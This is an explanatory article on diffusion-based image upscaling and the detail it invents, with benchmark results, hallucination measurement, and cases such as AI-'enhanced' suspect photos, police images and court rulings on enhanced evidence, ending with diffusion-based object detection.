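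Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that a model's expected squared error is always exactly twice the minimum if it draws its answer from the true distribution of originals that fit the input. The original and the drawn answer vary independently around the same average and by the same amount, so their expected squared distances from it add up. Doubling the error lowers PSNR by about 3 decibels.

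Blau and Michaeli separate two qualities of a restored image. Distortion is its difference from the particular original. Perceptual quality depends on how closely the outputs, as a collection, follow the distribution of natural images. An ideal judge who sees one image, equally likely to be real or restored, identifies it correctly with probability

p = 1/2 + d_TV / 2

where d_TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the two-pixel example, the judge always recognises the grey pair but can only guess when the model picks a sharp pair at random. The best perceptual quality possible at a distortion of at most D is

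P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here X is the original, X̂ the output, Δ any measure of the difference between two images, and d a distance between distributions, so a lower P is better. Blau and Michaeli proved that P(D) never rises as D grows, and that for most common choices of d the curve is steepest where distortion is lowest. A model at this limit can improve one quality only by worsening the other. A better choice of Δ can weaken the trade-off but not remove it. Models far from the limit can improve on both.

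For squared error, *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the exact curve, which comes from work that includes *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021):

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D* is the smallest possible error, and P* is the perceptual distance of the averaging model. The best compromises lie between the averaged output and a sharp one. Halfway between them, the two-pixel model would output a faint edge, (0.25, 0.75) or (0.75, 0.25), with an error of 0.3125 per pixel. Moving halfway to a fully sharp picture therefore adds 0.0625 to the error, and moving the rest of the way adds 0.1875.

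### Giving the denoiser the small picture

Diffusion upscaling goes back to SR3, which Saharia, Ho and colleagues introduced in *Image Super-Resolution via Iterative Refinement* (2021). SR3 first enlarges the small picture to the target size by bicubic interpolation, a fixed formula that fills the gaps with smooth values. At every step, it stacks this blurry enlargement onto the noisy image, and the network learns to predict the noise from both. During training, the enlargement comes from a shrunken copy of the sharp original. The network can take broad shapes from the enlargement but has to supply the fine texture itself.

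Saharia and colleagues compared SR3 with a network of the same design trained to minimise squared error in a single pass. On natural pictures enlarged from 64 by 64 to 256 by 256 pixels, the single-pass network had the better PSNR (27.9 against 26.4), while SR3 had the better FID (5.2 against 15.2). In a related test, an image classifier misidentified 31.7% of SR3's pictures and 38.3% of the single-pass network's blurrier pictures.

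They also enlarged faces from 16 by 16 to 128 by 128 pixels and asked people to choose between SR3's version and the real photograph. People chose SR3's version almost half the time, even when they saw the small picture beside it. But SR3 tended to produce smooth skin, dropping moles, pimples and piercings. The team advised against any real-world use until developers understood and reduced such biases.

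### Reusing text-to-image models

SR3 learned from cleanly shrunk images, but real low-resolution photographs are also blurred, noisy and compressed in unknown ways. Later developers therefore train on images they have damaged with random mixtures of blur, noise and compression. Many also start from a text-to-image model, which has already learned what a wide range of objects look like.

StableSR, described by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Diffusion Prior for Real-World Image Super-Resolution*, keeps Stable Diffusion's weights fixed and trains a small encoder beside them. From the small picture, the encoder and a few added layers compute two numbers, α and β, for each internal feature F of the large model, and change it to

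F̂ = (1 + α) · F + β

The encoder also receives the step number, and its influence is strongest at the noise levels where the content of the picture takes shape. The added parts have about 150 million parameters, 11.5% of the whole system. Because diffusion models sometimes shift colours, StableSR ends by adjusting the mean and spread of each colour channel to match the input. Without this adjustment, its PSNR on RealSR, a test set of real photographs, fell from 24.65 to 22.24.

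Yang, Wu and colleagues introduced a related system, PASD, in *Pixel-Aware Stable Diffusion for Realistic Image Super-Resolution and Personalized Stylization* (2023). They found that ControlNet alone followed the input too loosely and visibly changed the structure of the picture. PASD instead uses an attention layer that compares the features of the image being generated with those of the small picture, position by position.

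### How a wrong word produces a wrong object

StableSR normally uses an empty prompt. PASD runs three recognition models on the small picture and conditions on the resulting class, object names and caption. On RealSR, adding these cues and a negative prompt with words such as "blurry" improved FID from 53.9 to 47.3, but lowered PSNR from 27.9 to 25.9.

The recognition models work from a damaged picture and can misidentify what it shows. *SeeSR* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a badly blurred ship. A captioning model described it wrongly, and PASD produced a bird. When a tagging model supplied the word "airplane" instead, the ship came out distorted.

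Guidance can make such a mistake much worse. Suppose that, from the blurred picture alone, a ship is nine times as likely as an aircraft. If the tag "airplane" has a probability of 0.9 given an aircraft and 0.1 given a ship, conditioning on it makes the two equally likely. A guidance scale of w = 2 then multiplies the odds in favour of the aircraft by roughly another 9² = 81. The finished picture may be sharp, with convincing wings and windows, and still match the blurred original when scaled back down.

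To prevent wrong tags, Wu and colleagues trained SeeSR's tagging model on damaged pictures until its output resembled the original model's output for the clean versions. SeeSR also uses the tagging model's internal features, which carry information about objects that narrowly miss being tagged.

To test whether objects survived, Wu and colleagues ran an object detector on upscaled versions of 5,000 damaged photographs. The detector's average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and naming objects, was 49.1 on the originals, 21.1 after SeeSR, 18.3 after StableSR and 15.5 after PASD. PASD scored below StableSR despite its extra cues, which suggests that unreliable words may do more harm than no words. The two systems also differ in other ways, however. Even after SeeSR, the score was less than half that of the originals, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a heavily damaged picture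 can still lead to wrong tags and objects.

Leaving out text cues does not solve the problem either. Without them, StableSR turned the same blurred ship into something between a ship and a building, and DiffBIR, another upscaler, turned it into a fish.

### What the quality scores reward

No single score covers both accuracy and appearance, so researchers usually report several:

| Score | What it compares | What it rewards | What it can miss |
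|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Each pixel with the original | Cautious, averaged values | Blur |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure in small patches with the original | Edges in the right place | Missing fine texture |
| LPIPS | Neural-network features with those of the original | Similar texture and shapes | A small change in meaning, such as one digit |
| No-reference scores (MUSIQ, CLIP-IQA, MANIQA, NIQE) | The output with general standards of image quality | Sharp, natural-looking detail | Whether the detail is true |

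PSNR can give a good picture a very low score. If a fabric has black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, and an upscaler draws them perfectly but one pixel too far to the right, every pixel value is off by 1, the full range from black to white, and the mean squared error is 1. A plain grey patch scores better, with an error of only 0.25. Saharia and colleagues make the same point about strands of hair and leopard spots, which no upscaler can place exactly.

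No-reference scores have the opposite weakness. *Hallucination Score* (2025) points out that they miss invented detail if it is of high quality. Blau and Michaeli therefore recommend reporting one score of each kind. That works in a laboratory, where the original is available, but someone enlarging an old family photograph has no original to compare the result with and so cannot use PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS.

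### Faster and larger systems

StableSR takes 200 steps, so it needs about 15 seconds for a 512 by 512 pixel image. Much recent work reduces the number of steps to one. According to *MeanSR* (2026), SinSR learns to do this by distillation from a slower upscaler, while CTMSR learns without a teacher model. OSEDiff starts from the small image instead of random noise and uses a pretrained diffusion model to make its output more like natural images. *Efficient Difficulty-Aware Dynamic Routing for Diffusion-Based Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (2026) describes spurious detail as a common problem of one-step models.

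*DriftSR* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a one-step upscaler with one goal for matching the original picture and another for texture. For the texture goal, a frozen diffusion model computes features at each position of the output, and training pulls them towards similar features in the original and away from those elsewhere in the output. Too strong a pull would create plausible texture that conflicts with the small input picture, so DriftSR adjusts the pull at each position according to how well the structure there agrees with that input.

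Zhu and colleagues compared 13 upscalers. These are the results for seven of them on RealSR:

| Upscaler | Underlying image model | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableSR | Stable Diffusion 2 | 24.6 | 0.300 | 65.9 |
| SeeSR | Stable Diffusion 2 | 25.1 | 0.301 | 69.8 |
| OSEDiff | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 25.1 | 0.292 | 69.1 |
| FiDeSR | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 26.2 | 0.261 | 69.6 |
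| TSD-SR | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 24.8 | 0.274 | 71.2 |
| StrSR | FLUX | 22.9 | 0.267 | 68.5 |
| DriftSR | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 24.4 | 0.329 | 71.3 |

DriftSR had the best MUSIQ score of all 13 upscalers but the worst LPIPS. FiDeSR beat StableSR on all three measures, so upscaled images have become both more accurate and better-looking since 2023. The FLUX-based system had a low PSNR, which shows that a more powerful image model did not by itself bring the result closer to the real scene.

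The trade-off was even clearer in a competition for fourfold upscaling. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 31 teams once by PSNR and once by a combined perceptual score. One team won both rankings, but the teams in second to ninth place for perceptual quality took the bottom eight places for PSNR. Several teams tried to do well on both measures by running a conservative restoration model first and then a diffusion or flow model to add texture.

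Four of the six terms added up in the perceptual score were no-reference scores. The runner-up on PSNR had a perceptual score of 3.77, and the runner-up on perceptual quality had 4.77. Almost all of the difference came from those four terms, because the two teams' results were about equally close to the originals by LPIPS and a similar measure. *The First Challenge on Mobile Real-World Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026* (2026) used the same formula for upscalers that run on a phone chip and combined it with speed. A developer who optimises for such a ranking has little reason to prefer true detail to attractive detail.

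### Fidelity weights and guidance

StableSR has a fidelity weight, w, which controls how much information from the small picture enters the decoder at the end. Wang and colleagues describe low values as favouring realism and high values as favouring fidelity. Their results on RealSR are less tidy:

| Fidelity weight w | PSNR | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.07 | 65.8 |
| 0.5 | 24.65 | 65.9 |
| 0.75 | 25.37 | 62.4 |
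| 1 | 24.70 | 64.1 |

PSNR also peaked at a setting of 0.75 on the other two test sets with originals, so the highest setting was not the most faithful. PASD has a similar control, which sets how much of the small picture is mixed into the initial noise. Mixing in more of the picture raised PSNR but lowered the visual quality score.

The guidance scale works in the other direction. With a negative prompt against cartoons and low quality, raising StableSR's scale from 2.5 to 7.5 increased MUSIQ from 66.0 to 67.3 and reduced PSNR from 24.4 to 23.5. At the top setting, pictures could look oversharpened. (In this convention, 1 means no guidance.)

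All these settings change the average result over many pictures, but none guarantees that a particular face or number is right. A user without the original can't measure which setting came closest to it.

### Matching the input and drawing several samples

A stricter check is to shrink the output again and compare it with the input. SR3's error was 2.68 on the scale that Saharia and colleagues used, compared with 33.8 and 161.1 for two older face upscalers. But the single-pass network's error was almost the same, at 2.71, although its blurry pictures looked very different from SR3's.

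Some diffusion methods enforce the match during generation. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, split each step of such a method into two parts. The diffusion model first proposes a more natural image. The program then applies a correction that reduces

‖y − A(x̂_0)‖²

where y is the small picture, x̂_0 is the current estimate of the finished image and A is the shrinking operation. If the current estimate in the two-pixel example is (0.2, 0.6), its average is 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the correction raises both pixels to (0.3, 0.7). It has no bearing on which of the two should be the white one. That choice came from the diffusion model, and Jin and colleagues identify the model's proposal as a point where unsupported detail enters.

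A perfect match guarantees only that the output is one of the pictures that could have produced the input. The pairs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) all pass. An attacker who tampers with an upscaler could therefore insert a false detail that passes the check. The check also depends on knowing A. For a photograph from an unknown phone that a messaging app has compressed, the program has to estimate A, and a wrong estimate may lead it to reject the true picture. When A is known, a failed check is still useful because it shows that the upscaler changed something the input recorded.

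Drawing several samples can show which details the input does not determine. If a user upscales the grey pixel a hundred times, a good sampler returns each sharp pair about fifty times, which shows that the order is unknown. If a digit on a number plate is a 3 in some samples and an 8 in others, neither reading is reliable.

Agreement between samples is weaker evidence that a detail is correct. Saharia and colleagues found that SR3 produced nearly the same picture every time from a given input, even though many other pictures would have matched the input, so a digit that stays the same in twenty samples may only reflect the model's tendency to produce it. One-step systems that start from the small picture instead of random noise have no noise to vary, so running them again gives the same result.

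## Invented detail in upscaled images and its consequences

A diffusion upscaler produces one of the many sharp images that match the low-resolution original, so some of the detail it adds will be false. Much of this false detail is harmless, such as misplaced leaves on a distant tree, but a wrong digit on a number plate can send the police to the wrong address. Anyone who wants to measure the problem has to decide first which false details count.

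### What counts as a hallucination

*Hallucination Score* defines a hallucination as anything in the upscaled image that could not plausibly have been present in the small one. It also includes anything that differs from the real scene, to the extent that a viewer can recognise it as wrong. Checking the first criterion requires only the small image, but the second requires the original and is a matter of degree. Ordinary blur doesn't count, because it leaves detail out without adding any.

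The paper illustrates five types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong semantics | A stone grows feathers, or a boat appears on open water |
| Altered scene | Dry ground in a park becomes water |
| Distorted detail | The texture of a wall or shirt is visibly wrong |
| Lost detail | A noticeable feature is missing from an otherwise sharp picture |
| False text | A sign carries different or unreadable lettering |

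This definition depends on what viewers notice, which suits a phone maker worried about annoyed customers but is less suitable for identification. If an upscaler moves a mole from one cheek to the other, most viewers would see a normal face, but a police officer comparing the picture with a suspect could draw the wrong conclusion. Jin and colleagues put such errors in a separate category for plausible details that the input doesn't support and that people can find only by comparing the result with the original.

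### How well standard scores detect hallucinations

*Hallucination Score* measured hallucinations in upscaled images by running 92 damaged photographs separately through StableSR, SeeSR and PASD. Eleven people rated the 276 results from 1 (several severe hallucinations) to 5 (none). GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, rated the same results. For each one, it received the small picture, the upscaled one and the original, along with instructions not to penalise blur alone.

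GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the average human rating, where 1 means both put the pictures in the same order and 0 means no relation. This is only moderate agreement, but people also disagreed with each other, and GPT-4o was typically no further from the human average than individual raters were. The 0.54 figure is rough because there were few pictures.

The team then had GPT-4o rate 3,000 pictures from each of four upscalers and compared the ratings with other measures. A positive number in the table means that pictures with better scores tended to have fewer hallucinations:

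| Measure | Rank correlation with GPT-4o's rating |
|---|---|
| CLIP features (intermediate layers) | 0.35 |
| DINOv2 features (intermediate layers) | 0.32 |
| Mean squared error | 0.25 |
| SSIM | 0.22 |
| LPIPS | 0.17 |
| DISTS, another comparison of neural features | 0.02 |
| Sharpness | −0.22 |
| MUSIQ | −0.23 |

Even the features of CLIP and DINOv2, neural networks that capture what an image shows, tracked hallucinations only weakly. Some of this weakness may come from GPT-4o, because its ratings match people's only moderately. Images with better MUSIQ scores, which reward good-looking detail, tended to have more hallucinations.

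GPT-4o gave a score of 1 or 2 to 56.5% of PASD's pictures, 37.9% of SeeSR's and 24.9% of StableSR's. The share was 19.3% for Swin2SR, an older type of upscaler that produces blurrier pictures. SeeSR did worse than StableSR, although an object detector had found more of the real objects in SeeSR's pictures. Apparently, an upscaler can preserve more of the real scene than another and still invent more detail.

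Images that caused trouble for one upscaler also tended to cause trouble for the others, so running a second upscaler doesn't provide a fully independent check on the first.

### Training an upscaler to hallucinate less

GPT-4o is expensive to run and gives its verdict in text, so developers can't easily use it to adjust an upscaler's weights. The team used the neural features instead and rewarded the upscaler for matching the original's features:

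r = cos(g(x̂), g(x)) + λ · cos(m(x̂), m(x))

Here x̂ is the upscaled picture, x the original, g the DINOv2 or CLIP features, m the output of the MUSIQ model, and λ a small weight. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In a simplified example, one feature responds to feathers and another to stone. The original stone has the values (0, 1), and the upscaled version, with some feathers, has (0.6, 0.8). The similarity is 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and it would rise to 1 if the feathers disappeared.

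During training, the program upscales a picture, computes the reward and works backwards through the denoising steps to find how each weight affected it. It changes only a small set of added weights, so that the model keeps most of what it already knows. The training took 200 steps. These are the results with DINOv2 features on the 3,000 test pictures:

| | SeeSR | SeeSR with reward | PASD | PASD with reward |
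|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score (higher is better) | 2.99 | 3.85 | 2.54 | 3.74 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.319 | 0.255 | 0.369 | 0.264 |
| MUSIQ (higher is better) | 68.7 | 70.3 | 65.5 | 70.2 |
| PSNR (higher is better) | 23.7 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 22.5 |

The hallucination score rose substantially, and it also rose on real low-resolution photographs, from 2.92 to 3.69 for SeeSR. But GPT-4o gave these scores, and human raters judged only the original upscalers. The pictures became less jarring, but PSNR fell in every case, meaning that they matched the original less closely pixel by pixel. According to the paper, the method reduces only implausible hallucinations, and plausible ones may remain.

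The choice of reward strongly affects both hallucination and image quality. Using only the last layer of DINOv2 raised SeeSR's hallucination score, where higher means fewer hallucinations, to 4.25, but its MUSIQ score fell to 31.7 because the pictures turned blurry. Plain enlargement by a fixed formula also produces blurry pictures, and scored 4.67 for that reason. Replacing the DINOv2 features with squared error, while keeping a small reward for MUSIQ, produced the highest MUSIQ score in the experiment, 75.0, but also by far the most hallucinations, with a score of 1.61.

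### Changing the sampling instead of the weights

In June 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed a method that needs no retraining. It changes only the diffusion model's proposal at each step, not the correction towards the input. The method tests whether the model's proposed change stays the same when the starting point is slightly different.

Suppose that a pixel is at 0.50 and the model proposes moving it to 0.58, a change of +0.08. The program steps back a little in the opposite direction, to 0.48, and asks the model again. If the model now proposes 0.53, the change from there is only +0.05. The program applies this smaller change to the real position and moves the pixel to 0.55. If the model had again proposed +0.08, the step would have stayed the same. In symbols, with p for the model's proposal and x_adv for the test position:

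x̃_{t−1} = x_t + (p(x_adv) − x_adv)

Jin and colleagues did not test this on upscaling. They tested it on related tasks, mainly filling in a missing square and removing blur in 1,000 photographs of faces. Three readers compared the new method with the standard one, first without the original and then with it. The table shows how many pictures had a majority for each:

| Task | Original shown? | New method | Standard method | No preference |
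|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing square | No | 68 | 6 | 926 |
| Missing square | Yes | 102 | 10 | 888 |
| Even blur | No | 7 | 6 | 987 |
| Even blur | Yes | 25 | 4 | 971 |
| Motion blur | No | 2 | 4 | 994 |
| Motion blur | Yes | 23 | 5 | 972 |

Readers had no preference on at least 88% of the pictures in every test, so the overall improvement is small. When they did have a preference on the missing square, they chose the new method about nine times out of ten. On photographs of everyday objects, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

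Readers' preferences on the blurred faces also depended heavily on whether they had the original. On evenly blurred faces, they preferred the new method by 25 to 4 when they had the original, but the result was 7 to 6 when they did not.

### Faces and medical scans

An upscaler fills in missing detail with whatever was common in its training pictures, so its errors should affect people who are rare in those pictures more. The best-known example is from June 2020, when PULSE, an upscaler from Duke University, turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. PULSE used a GAN, not a diffusion model, and one picture isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

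Better sampling would not remove the imbalance. If a blurred face fits two groups equally well, and 80% of the population belongs to group A and 20% to group B, an upscaler that always chooses the likelier group will depict every such face as a member of A. A perfect sampler draws A in 80% of cases and B in 20%, so its pictures as a whole have the right mix. However, it still gives a member of B the wrong group 80% of the time, compared with 20% for a member of A. Real inputs usually contain more information than this, which narrows the gap, but the most degraded pictures come close to this example.

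In medical images, the rare feature may be the disease. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained models to convert one type of brain scan into another. The models removed tumours when the target scans used in training were healthy, and added tumours to healthy brains when the target scans contained them. These models were again GANs, and they converted scans rather than enlarging them, so the experiment gives no error rate for current diffusion upscalers. However, the mechanism applies to any model that learns what a typical scan looks like.

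### "Enhanced" pictures of suspects and shootings

The most visible harm from invented detail so far has come from people trying to help investigators. On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. The FBI published grainy pictures of a man it wanted to identify, and users of X asked Grok to enhance them. According to PolitiFact, Grok produced images of a different person and replaced the flag design on the man's shirt with random shapes. When one user asked for better quality, Grok returned a lookalike of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader.

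The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah shared one of these pictures on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect". According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), the original did not contain the watch on the man's left wrist, the meaningless symbol on his cap or the person standing behind him. CBS News reported that the office later added that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced and had distorted the clothing and face. *Computer, Enhance*, an article in the newsletter The Present Age, notes that Grok's watermark had been visible all along.

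The false face continued to mislead people after the police had arrested a suspect. DW reports that people compared his booking photograph with the AI picture, found differences in the ears and mouth, and concluded that the FBI had the wrong man.

On 7 January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and users asked Grok to "unmask" him. This request went beyond enhancement, because the covered part of his face was not in the image. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR (2026) that even ordinary AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details, so an enhanced picture may look clear but be useless for identifying anyone.

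The invented face spread with the name Steve Grove, though it is unclear where the name came from. People attacked Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who had no connection with the shooting. They also targeted Steven Grove, a gun-shop owner in Missouri, who told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota (Tuquero, 2026, *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*). Court documents later identified the agent as someone else. *Computer, Enhance* quotes a post that showed the false face and called on people to find the man's address. The post received thousands of likes.

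In February, after the FBI released doorbell footage in the disappearance of Nancy Guthrie, an 84-year-old woman in Arizona, users again asked Grok to remove a suspect's mask.

### The altered images of Alex Pretti

On 24 January 2026, a border agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. One widely shared picture showed an agent pointing a gun at him. Farid judged it to be an AI-enhanced version of a real video frame, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online*. Another agent in the picture had no head. Senator Dick Durbin displayed the picture during a speech on the Senate floor, The Peninsula reported, and his office later said it regretted the mistake.

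Other altered images concerned the central dispute in the case, whether Pretti had been brandishing a gun. Federal officials said he had, and local authorities denied it. *Computer, Enhance* describes AI-altered pictures that seemed to show a gun in his hand, although verified footage from several angles showed a phone. Users also tried to match an official photograph of Pretti's gun to blurry video. Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat explained in CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* that their tools produced sharp pictures of a weapon that did not match Pretti's.

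The television channel MS NOW broadcast a flattering AI version of Pretti's portrait, with broader shoulders. It had taken the picture from the internet without realising that somebody had edited it, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). With so many altered pictures circulating, some people began to dismiss genuine video of the shooting as fake.

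### Police photographs

In January 2026, police in League City, Texas, published an AI-altered booking photograph of a woman accused of theft. *League City police to review policies* (Shay, 2026) reports that the original was blurry and an officer had used the design program Canva to make it clearer. The department had no rules on AI. It said it would retrain jail staff to take sharp pictures, which is a better solution than enhancing blurry ones. Shay reports no specific change to the woman's features, but a booking photograph is a record of what someone looked like, and the public could not check whether this one was accurate.

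In September 2026, Auckland police posted a picture of a stolen bass guitar they had recovered. They described it as a Fender worth NZ$4,299, but the guitar in the picture carried the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. After commenters joked about the price, police admitted that a staff member had used AI "to enhance the focus of the photo", against their own procedures, according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), which an AI system wrote from reporting by the broadcaster RNZ. The false logo came to light because many people know guitars, but a false scratch on the body would probably have gone unnoticed.

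Invented detail can appear even when the user doesn't ask for enhancement. In the summer of 2025, an officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a photograph of seized drugs (The Star, *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook*, 2025). ChatGPT also garbled the text on the packaging and removed some items. When people questioned the picture, the department's leaders at first assumed that the nonsense text was really on the drug packets, Police1 reported.

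Most of these cases involved a general editor rather than a dedicated upscaler. Grok and ChatGPT can change anything in a picture, and Canva is a general design program. Fiorella describes the tools behind the gun pictures as upscalers but does not name them, and Auckland police have not said what their staff member used. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a system such as SeeSR would make comparable errors. They show that people expect "enhance" to reveal what was really there, whichever kind of program they use.

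### Enhanced images in court

In *State v. Puloka*, a murder case in King County, Washington, the defendant was accused of shooting three people dead outside a bar in 2021 and claimed self-defence. The defence wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that a video editor had processed with dedicated enhancement software from Topaz Labs. In March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough refused to admit the enhanced version.

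Washington courts admit a new scientific technique only if the relevant experts generally accept it, a rule known as the Frye test. McCullough held that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts rather than people who produce videos, and forensic video analysts had not accepted AI enhancement. The software had created about sixteen pixels for every original pixel, using a method that no forensic expert had reviewed. The judge also expected the enhanced video to confuse the jury and lead to a long dispute about how the software worked.

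Topaz released its first diffusion model for video only in 2025, so the software in this case probably used an older kind of network. The court's reasoning applies at least as strongly to diffusion models, which can produce a different image each time they run on the same input. However, the ruling came from one trial court and doesn't bind others. To accept a particular upscaler, a future court would need evidence of its error rate on the kind of picture in dispute.

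Later rulings on AI evidence have mostly concerned material other than upscaled images. In *Matter of Weber* (October 2024), a financial expert had checked calculations with a chatbot. The New York court held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that a Frye hearing should come before its admission. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (September 2025), a California judge dismissed a civil case after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video as testimony. That case involved deliberate fabrication, whereas someone who submits an upscaled picture may believe it is accurate.

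In August 2025, the US federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for comment. If a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, the rule would require the evidence to meet the standard for expert testimony, which calls for sufficient data, reliable methods and reliable application of those methods to the case. A lawyer could then no longer avoid questions about an upscaler by having a non-expert witness present the image.

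Forensic practice has long allowed some enhancement. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, which writes guidance for American examiners, advises them to preserve the original, work on a copy and record each step so that another trained examiner can repeat it. Examiners may, for example, adjust the brightness of the whole picture or average several frames of a still scene. Averaging sixteen frames reduces random noise to a quarter of its level in a single frame, and the improvement comes from real measurements.

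Enlargement by a fixed formula also creates pixels that the camera never recorded. In the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Wisconsin, the defence objected to a prosecutor zooming in on a picture on a tablet, and the judge put the burden on the prosecution to show that this would not distort it. The objection has some logic, but a fixed formula carries very different risks from diffusion upscaling, because it computes each new pixel from its neighbours and can't add a logo or a watch.

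Repeatability alone doesn't make an AI upscaler reliable. An examiner could save the model's weights, settings and starting noise and reproduce the picture exactly, including any digit the model invented. With a hosted service, even repeating the result may be impossible, because the company can replace the model without notice.

### Using an upscaled picture alongside the original

A strict ban on AI enhancement would give up some benefits. Someone restoring a family photograph may prefer a plausible face to a blur, and a false texture in the curtains does no damage. In an investigation, an upscaled picture can provide leads for officers to test by other means. If it appears to show a number plate ending in 8, they can check whether that plate belongs to a car of the right make and colour and look for the car on other cameras. The picture doesn't have to be reliable for this, as long as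 nobody counts it as evidence that this reading of the plate is right.

An examiner who has seen a sharp 8 in the upscaled image may find it hard to read the blurred digit in the original with an open mind. It is safer to read the original first and write down every digit that would fit before opening the upscaled version. If several upscaled samples disagree, the examiner should keep all of them, because selecting the clearest one hides the uncertainty.

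An upscaled picture should appear next to the original at the same size, with a label naming the software. This works in a case file or an exhibition but much less well online, where people can crop the pair and repost only the sharper half. The sheriff's office in Utah passed on a picture that still carried Grok's watermark. Police who want the public's help to identify a suspect therefore do better to publish only the blurred original, which at least shows how little the camera recorded.

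## Diffusion models that locate objects

An object detector gives each object it finds a box, a class name and a confidence score. Developers have trained diffusion models to denoise the boxes, attached detectors to the internal signals of an image generator, and used a generator to colour in the objects. They also use diffusion models to generate training images for ordinary detectors, which leaves the detectors' design unchanged.

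Researchers judge whether a predicted box is correct by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels lies 20 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The box counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

Average precision (AP) ranks a detector's boxes by confidence and combines how many are correct with how many of the real objects they find. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 classes of everyday object, AP is averaged over several IoU thresholds, so boxes that fit objects closely score higher.

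### Denoising boxes

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *DiffusionDet*, applied the noising procedure to boxes. The four numbers of a box are the two coordinates of its centre, its width and its height, each as a fraction of the image's size. If a training photograph contains three cars, the program adds 297 random boxes, so that every photograph has 300. It then rescales each number b:

x = (2b − 1) · s

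With the scale s = 2, a box centre at b = 0.6 becomes 0.4. The program adds noise with the same formula as for pixels. At a step where ᾱ_t = 0.25, a random draw of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.866 × 0.5 = 0.633, which converts back to 0.658. In a photograph 1,000 pixels wide, this moves the centre of the box from pixel 600 to pixel 658, while a draw of −1 would move it to pixel 333.

A larger scale makes the noise weaker relative to the box. With s = 1, the draw of 0.5 would have moved the centre to 767. Chen and colleagues got an AP of 45.8 with a scale of 2, 45.0 with 1 and 38.9 with 0.1. They suggest that boxes need gentler noise than pictures because a box has only four numbers.

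An image encoder processes the photograph once and produces a grid of features. For each noisy box, a second network, the decoder, takes the features inside the box and predicts the clean box and its class. The image generators described earlier usually predict the noise instead. Training rewards predictions that match a real object and teaches the network to label the rest as background.

When someone uses the detector, there are no true boxes to start from, so the program draws 300 boxes at random. A box that covers half a car contains enough of it for the decoder to shift the box towards the rest. The program can stop there or use DDIM, the sampling method described earlier, to prepare the boxes for another step.

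Some boxes will have landed on empty road. Before the next step, the program replaces low-confidence boxes with new random ones, a procedure called box renewal. This gives the decoder inputs more like those in training, which did not include failed predictions. At the end, the program combines the predictions from all steps and removes duplicates. Without DDIM or box renewal, AP fell from 45.8 after one step to 44.1 after three, but with both it rose to 46.6.

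### Choosing speed or accuracy after training

Because the starting boxes are random, an operator can change their number, or the number of steps, without retraining the detector. Chen and colleagues trained the detector only on COCO, then tested these changes on COCO and on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowded scenes with about 23 people per photograph. The CrowdHuman scores use a single IoU threshold of 0.5, so they are not comparable with the COCO scores.

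| Setting | AP on COCO | AP on CrowdHuman | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 boxes, one step | 45.8 | 66.6 | 30 |
| 300 boxes, two steps | 46.5 | 69.7 | 20 |
| 1,000 boxes, one step | 46.8 | 71.0 | 24 |

The CrowdHuman score reached 71.9 with 2,000 boxes and 71.4 with 300 boxes and four steps. The gain on COCO was much smaller. An operator could therefore use a fast setting for a quiet car park and a slower one for a busy station.

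Sparse R-CNN, a detector similar to DiffusionDet but with a fixed set of learned starting boxes, also scored 66.6 on CrowdHuman. Its score fell to 52.6 when Chen and colleagues ran its decoder four times in a row. DiffusionDet benefits from repetition because it was trained on boxes at every level of noise.

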